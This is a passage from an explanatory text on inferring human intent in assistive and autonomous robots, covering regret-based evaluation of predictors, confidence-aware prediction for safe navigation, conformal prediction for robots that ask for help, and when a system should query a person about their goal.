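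The conversion to probabilities can also understate how much worse one mistake is than another. Suppose the man wants the desk, and the wheelchair can take him there (a reward of 0), wait (−1) or drive to the door (−10). The conversion gives these actions probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and nearly zero. Regret is then 0.46 for waiting and 0.73 for driving to the door, although the second mistake loses ten times as much reward as the first. A builder who cares about rare disasters should look at regret in both rewards and probabilities.

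Nakamura and colleagues used several measures to pick out the worst 20 of 96 simulated 20-second drives. The drives with the largest prediction errors overlapped only 35% with those that had the highest regret. In one drive with a large error, the software kept wrongly predicting that a distant car would change lanes, but this error had no effect on what its own car should do.

They then tested whether regret could help them choose training data. They retrained the predictor on different sets of 20 drives and measured the collision cost in held-out high-regret drives. The original predictor had a collision cost of 10.8. Retraining on the 20 drives with the lowest regret reduced it to 7.5, on 20 random drives to 7.2, and on the 20 drives with the highest regret to 3.8. The collision cost was about half as large with the high-regret data as with the low-regret data, although the average prediction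 error in the same test drives was only about 14% lower.

This is encouraging, but the high-regret test set contained only three drives. Nakamura and colleagues describe the result as competitive with retraining on all 76 available drives, which is generous, since using all of them reduced the collision cost to 1.2. Their more persuasive finding is that prediction error and driving quality were related only in the high-regret drives, so in the others a builder could improve the predictions without making the car safer.

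A small trial with a real wheeled robot showed the same distinction. Regret was 0.31 when the robot wrongly expected a person to block its goal and came too close to them. It was 0.05 when the robot mispredicted the person's path but still reached its goal, about the same as when it predicted correctly (0.08).

Calculating regret means finding the best action in hindsight while assuming that everyone else would have moved exactly as they did in the recording, so the dynamics gap can make the result wrong. If the car had braked earlier, a pedestrian might have stepped out sooner, and a different action might have been best. The error is probably small over a second or two and larger over a long negotiation at a junction, but confirming this still requires closed-loop tests.

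Other researchers are looking for offline scores that track driving quality more closely. Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, combine accuracy with how well a predictor covers the different directions a road user might go, and adjust the balance according to how critical the situation is. They report that this score reflected driving performance on a closed-loop benchmark better than the usual error measures. Coverage matters for intent because if a pedestrian will probably wait but might cross, a predictor that outputs only the more likely future gives the car no reason to slow down.

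### The same gap in prosthetic hands

Software in a powered prosthetic hand uses muscle signals from the user's forearm to classify which movement she intends. Developers usually report its accuracy on recorded signals. In 2015, Max Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues compared several such offline measures and found that none predicted how well the software worked in real time.

Accuracy can be misleading partly because it can count easy successes. Suppose the software chooses among ten movements, and the developer scores each of the ten separately as a yes or a no. If the user wants to make a fist and the software opens the hand, those two movements are scored as wrong and the other eight as right, so the software scores 80%. Software that chose at random would average 82% by this method, but 10% if the developer counted only whether it chose the intended movement.

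Even a better measure of this kind leaves out the user's reactions. When a real hand starts to open by mistake, the user sees it and changes her muscle activity, which may correct the error quickly or make it worse. The cursor method that Wilson and colleagues developed also depended on such corrections. Open-loop accuracy counts errors the same way whether they are scattered or consecutive, but an isolated error lasting a tenth of a second may barely be noticeable, while several in a row could make someone drop a cup.

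### How people adapt to the system

Users also change their behaviour in response to help. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, when the robot arm moved aggressively towards the wrong object, users quickly moved against it to regain control. This lowered the robot's confidence, and the arm started following them again. This reaction is a useful warning that the prediction is wrong, but it includes movements that people make only to counter the robot. A model trained on them could wrongly learn that people reach for a cup by first moving away from a bottle.

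Strong help can also make intentions harder to infer. Users moved less precisely when the aggressive robot was doing most of the work, which made their goals significantly harder to predict than when it helped timidly. Some followed the arm's movement without noticing they were no longer in control. If a user goes along with the arm, her movements match the robot's prediction partly because the arm was moving according to that prediction.

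A careless design can create a feedback loop in which the software counts its own actions as evidence of the user's intent. Suppose the wheelchair's software starts with equal probabilities for the door and the desk, then drives three steps towards the door while the man does nothing. If it treats the chair's movement as his choice, the probability of the door rises from 0.50 to 0.95 entirely because of its own driving. Using only his joystick commands as evidence avoids the worst of this, though he may also stop steering when he sees the chair moving by itself.

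People adapt to self-driving cars over weeks as well as seconds. Suppose half of the pedestrians at a kerb want to cross, and nobody else ever steps out. At first, 30% of those who want to cross step out in front of a self-driving car, so a person who stays on the kerb has a 41% chance of wanting to cross. After a few months, people have learned that these cars always stop, and 60% of those who want to cross step out. A person who stays on the kerb now has only a 29% chance of wanting to cross, but a model with the old figures would still estimate 41%. The estimate is wrong because the cars have changed how people act on their intentions, even though the intentions are the same.

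Hoffman and colleagues write that inferences about people quickly become outdated because people adapt to systems, and that most systems do not adapt in return. Collecting more data may not help, because recordings from a car that always stops show how people behave around that kind of car. If the builder later makes the car more assertive, those recordings may not predict how pedestrians will respond to it.

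A builder can reduce the problem by recording the person's own input, the model's prediction and the system's action separately, so that nobody later confuses them. Switching the assistance off on a small random share of occasions when this is safe also helps. Suppose a wheelchair user confirms his destination at the end of every trip, and the model predicts it correctly by the halfway point on 90% of assisted trips but only 75% of unassisted ones. The difference suggests that some of the apparent accuracy comes from the user going along with the chair. The unassisted trips are also better data for training the model's next version, because the model's predictions did not directly influence how he drove.

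## Detecting a wrong intent model in use and limiting the harm

An intent model that has passed every test can still be wrong for a particular user. The man in the wheelchair, for example, was heading for a lift, but his model included only the door and the desk as possible goals. Each movement he made past the door was unlikely under either goal, but the software didn't use that evidence.

### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

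Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use such surprises to estimate β while the system is running. They treat β as a measure of how well the model explains what the person is doing at the moment, rather than how reliable she is, and call it model confidence. The software keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every movement, shifting probability towards high values if the model predicted the movement well and towards low values if the movement was surprising. Between updates, the software evens out the probabilities slightly, so that old observations count for less and the confidence estimate can change again.

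Suppose a delivery robot shares the corridor with the man and has to keep out of his way. To keep the arithmetic short, it considers only β = 1 and β = 0, which means that he moves at random. When he reaches the door, the robot gives β = 1 a probability of 90% and β = 0 a probability of 10%. He then takes three steps beyond the door, away from both of the listed goals. Each step has a probability of 0.27 if β is 1 and 0.5 if β is 0, so the probability of β = 0 becomes

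(0.10 × 0.5³) / (0.10 × 0.5³ + 0.90 × 0.269³) = 0.42

After six such steps it would be 82%.

This changes where the robot can drive. Suppose it avoids any place where the man has more than a 1% chance of being. With β fixed at 1, the chance that he takes another five steps in the same direction is 0.14%. A robot that estimates β puts that chance at 0.44% when he is at the door and 1.4% after he has taken three surprising steps. It can plan a route through the spot five steps ahead of him when he is at the door, but not after those three steps.

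Fisac and colleagues also used a limit of 1%, for the probability of a collision. They point out that a designer has to choose this limit, because a robot that avoided every place a person might conceivably go could hardly move. Their planner uses the risk at the most dangerous moment of a route as the risk of the whole route, which underestimates the danger. They rely on frequent replanning to make up for this.

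### What a low β cannot reveal

A low β shows that the model explains someone's behaviour badly, but not why. Fisac and colleagues mention that the person may be avoiding an obstacle the robot can't see, walking to an unlisted destination, looking for something she has lost, or pacing while on the phone. A man going to the lift and a man wandering the corridor could both take the same three steps past the door.

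The two men will probably behave differently afterwards. The wanderer may turn round at any moment, so β = 0 describes him well. If the other man heads for the lift as reliably as β = 1 implies, he has a 21% chance of taking the next five steps without turning back. The robot estimates this chance at 1.4%, and its estimate would rise only to 3.1% if it were certain that β was 0. Lowering β spreads the probability over more places without concentrating it where he is going. The robot still leaves him room if its limit is 1%, but not if it is 5%.

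Watching for longer helps separate the two cases. Someone moving at random would take three steps in a given direction one time in eight, but ten steps only about one time in 1,000. A builder can have the software flag long, consistent runs of surprising movement and save the recordings, so someone can go and see what is at the end of the corridor. Fisac and colleagues suggest that the software could also re-estimate the model's other parameters when confidence falls, but that won't help if none of the possible values represents the lift.

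Software designed to detect a change of goal has the same limitation. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) detects when a partner switches goals partway through a task and adjusts its help, but it needs a complete list of the possible goals.

### Tests with recorded walks and in a crowded room

To test their method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. They replayed the recordings while a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, flew to a destination in the same space. They compared a quadcopter that estimated β with one that kept β fixed at 10 (high confidence) and one that kept it fixed at 0.05 (low confidence).

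| Setting | Distance kept from the person | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Person walks round a coffee spill that the robot can't see | Larger when estimating β | Shorter when estimating β |
| Person visits two known goals, then an unlisted one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter when estimating β |

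Surprisingly, the quadcopter that always had low confidence in its predictions came closer to people avoiding the spill than the one that estimated β did. This may be because spreading the probability over the whole room leaves little of it in any one place, including where the person is about to walk.

The people in the recordings couldn't react to the quadcopter, so the test doesn't show how the method works when people can react. The researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration. A later article, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), relates the method to reachability analysis, which works out everywhere someone could get to in a given time. Its hardware test was again a demonstration, with a small quadcopter and a pedestrian.

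The same idea can be applied to predictions from a neural network. In a scenario from *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), a car with the right of way approaches a junction at 21 metres a second, and a second car enters too early. The cars around the second car have stopped, so the network predicts that it will wait too. Software that tracks confidence in the network's predictions lowers it as soon as the second car moves, and detects a possible collision when the first car is 47.8 metres from the stop line. Without the confidence estimate, the software detects the danger at 5.83 metres, and the first car crashes despite braking as hard as it can. At 7 metres per second squared, the Tempe car's normal braking limit, stopping from 21 metres a second takes about 32 metres, so the earlier warning leaves enough room. But one scenario can't show how often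 such warnings would be false alarms.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the method with a real robot among up to five people. The software estimates β and the goal together, so its confidence in predicting how someone would walk can differ from one goal to another. It simulates thousands of possible futures for each person in parallel on a graphics processor. In a timing test, it could update its predictions for one person about 125 times a second. Lu and colleagues say earlier demonstrations had at most two people and a robot that moved slowly because its predictions were slow.

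Lu and colleagues had a robot patrol a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres while people walked to randomly assigned destinations that the robot didn't know. At first the robot was too cautious, because the places where people might go filled most of the free space. The researchers fixed this by making the software treat fast movement as almost impossible for anyone standing still. This assumption may be reasonable in that room, but it would be dangerous at a kerb, where someone standing still may suddenly run for a bus.

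There were still some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to errors in tracking people and to differences between the model and real behaviour. People also often changed their behaviour in response to the robot. The experiment shows that the method can run fast enough for a small crowd, but without a comparison with a robot that kept β fixed, we can't tell whether estimating β made the robot safer.

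### Keeping every plausible intent

When the possible intents can be listed, a system can keep every intent that is still plausible and, if more than one remains, ask the person which is right. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding which to keep. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that follow instructions in everyday language. If someone tells such a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter, the robot should ask which one they mean.

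A language model writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each choice a confidence. These confidences may be badly wrong, so the builder calibrates them with examples for which the right choice is known.

Suppose the builder has 400 such examples and wants the robot to keep the right choice at least 85% of the time. For each example, she subtracts the language model's confidence in the right choice from 1, so a high score means the model did badly. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, because 85% of 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.80, the robot keeps every choice with a confidence of at least 0.20. When the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, the robot keeps both and asks. When it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot keeps only the plastic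 bowl and acts.

If a new request comes from the same mix of situations as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The robot keeps the right choice whenever the score falls in the lowest 341 places, which has a probability of 341 / 401, or just over 85%. This guarantee holds however poor the language model is, but a poor model leaves more choices open, so the robot asks more often.

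The 85% is an average over all the sets of examples the builder might have collected, so an unlucky set could give a lower figure. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate to a stricter target, which gives them 99% confidence that their own set of 400 gives at least 85%. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by its worst step, because the robot's earlier actions affect the situations it meets later.

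They tested the method on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. The target was to complete 75% of the tasks. They compared the method with a simpler rule that adds choices in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a set level.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Tasks with at least one question |
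|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Simpler rule | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Conformal prediction | 74% | 58% | 92% |

Conformal prediction nearly doubled the number of completed tasks compared with never asking for help, and it required fewer questions than the simpler rule. But a person still had to help with 92% of the tasks, which would be too often for convenient use in a kitchen. The language model is from 2023, and a better one might require fewer questions.

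### When the guarantee doesn't hold

The guarantee depends on future requests resembling the calibration examples, and a robot's own behaviour can make them differ. Once people learn that it asks when unsure, they may stop saying which bowl they mean. Their requests would then be more ambiguous than the examples, and the robot may keep the right choice less than 85% of the time.

A method can also average 85% while hardly working for one group of people. If 90% of requests are of a common kind and the robot keeps the right choice for 94% of those, it can reach 85% overall while keeping the right choice for only 4% of the rest. A builder should therefore check the figure separately for different users and kinds of request.

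When only one choice remains, the robot acts on it without asking, even if it is wrong, so the robot's questions alone can't supply the data for this check. A builder can have the robot confirm a random sample of all requests, including those with only one choice left. With a sample of 200, she can estimate the coverage to within about five percentage points.

The calibration labels matter even more, because the method guarantees that the robot keeps the choice labelled as right. At the bus stop, for example, the annotators all relied on one cue and mislabelled 300 people in 1,000. A model that had learned the same cue and was calibrated against those labels would usually keep a single intent, and its measured coverage would be almost perfect, but it would be wrong about roughly the same 300 people.

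The coverage of people's real intentions could be as low as the coverage of the labels minus the share of wrong labels. If the model covers 95% of the labels and 30% of the labels are wrong, the builder can be sure of covering only 65% of real intentions. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot's users could state their true intentions while the robot collects calibration examples. This avoids the annotators' mistake, although users' reports have errors of their own.

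The person must also answer the robot's questions correctly. Suppose a robot with a target success rate of 85% asks for help on 60% of tasks, and its user picks the wrong option in a tenth of those. The success rate could then fall by up to six percentage points, to 79%. Ren and colleagues assumed faithful answers in their experiments and name this as a limitation.

### Inferring a route or letting people choose it

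A robot can also give people a way to state their intentions before it has to ask. In *Inference VS. Explicitness. Do We Really Need the Perfect Predictor?*, Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu compared this with inferring them, in an experiment where 18 volunteers each carried an aluminium bar with a robot through an area with at least eight routes to the goal.

In one condition, a neural network used the last two seconds of data to predict how hard and in which direction the volunteer would push over the next second, and the robot inferred the preferred route from this prediction. In another condition, the volunteer could press a button on the handle to go left, right or straight on at the next fork. Every volunteer had first done the task without either system.

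Volunteers pushed with an average force of 5.2 newtons when they had the buttons, compared with 8.0 when the robot predicted their pushes. The predictor did not significantly reduce the force compared with the first run. Volunteers rated both systems higher than the first run for trust, comfort and how smoothly the task went. They tended to find the buttons safer and easier, and the predictor more natural, but had no clear overall preference. One volunteer preferred "to have a way to take control when necessary".

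Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu conclude that letting people express their intentions achieves practically the same improvement as predicting them. The evidence for this is limited. The run without either system always came first, so practice could explain some of the higher ratings for both systems. With only 18 people, the experiment could also have missed a difference between the two. The lower force is better evidence for the buttons, because about half of the volunteers used them before the predictor and half after.

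The task also suited buttons because a fork has a few clear choices, the person was already holding the handle, and there was time to press. The predictor doesn't need the person to make a choice, so it could also help between forks, where she may only want to pass a little further from a wall.

### Deciding when to ask

A system should ask about a person's intent when the expected penalty for acting on a wrong guess exceeds the penalty for asking. In the earlier wheelchair example, driving to the wrong place had a penalty of 10. If interrupting the man to ask has a penalty of 0.5, the chair should ask whenever the probability of its best guess is below 95%. The overconfident model in that example gave the door a probability of just over 95% when the true probability was 71%, so the chair would drive without asking when it should ask. Checking the model's calibration on trips for which the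 man has confirmed his destination would reveal the overconfidence.

Questions probably become more burdensome as they add up. *PACT* (2026) describes a household robot with a daily limit on questions. In one of its methods, a language model receives the person's profile and earlier intents, the robot's current guesses, and the number of questions already asked that day. The model is instructed to ask "What is your true intent?" if the guesses contradict each other, don't fit the information about the person, or leave nothing reliable to act on. It doesn't ask if the guesses agree and seem sufficient. This reduces the number of questions, but guesses can agree because they share a mistake, as the annotators' answers did at the bus stop.

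A language model can also look for goals that the person forgot to mention. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests this by giving a model the robot's incomplete goals and the plan the person wants it to follow, then prompting the model to list all of the person's true goals. For example, if someone tells a robot to fetch a parcel by way of the laundry room, they may also want something from that room. Asking them would be safer than bringing back the laundry, because even a plausible guess may be wrong.

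*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) argues that repeated questions and demands for detailed instructions burden people. Its robot tries to avoid questions by steering people towards situations in which different goals call for different next moves. If the routes to two goals start in the same corridor, for instance, watching someone in the corridor reveals little about their goal, but their first move at the junction reveals a lot. People are spared the effort of answering, but the robot may cause them to take a detour, and they may object to being steered without knowing why. The method also can't identify a goal that the robot hasn't considered.

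A system that has inferred a person's intent can ask questions that are easier to answer. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu describe a robot that uses a person's gaze to predict which object she will choose. Once it is confident enough, it plans how to grasp the object but doesn't move until she confirms her choice aloud. She only has to say yes or no, and a wrong prediction delays her by a few seconds.

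People's words and actions may still conflict. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu note that people may be unaware that their behaviour doesn't match their intentions, or may be trying to deceive. Suppose the man in the wheelchair says he wants to go to the desk but keeps steering towards the door. He may have misspoken or changed his mind, or he may be avoiding something on the floor. If the chair always follows his words, it may drive him somewhere he no longer wants to go, but if it always follows the joystick, a slip of the hand can override a clear request. The chair can stop and ask again when it is safe to do so. Otherwise, it should do something acceptable for both goals, such as slowing down and leaving the steering to him.
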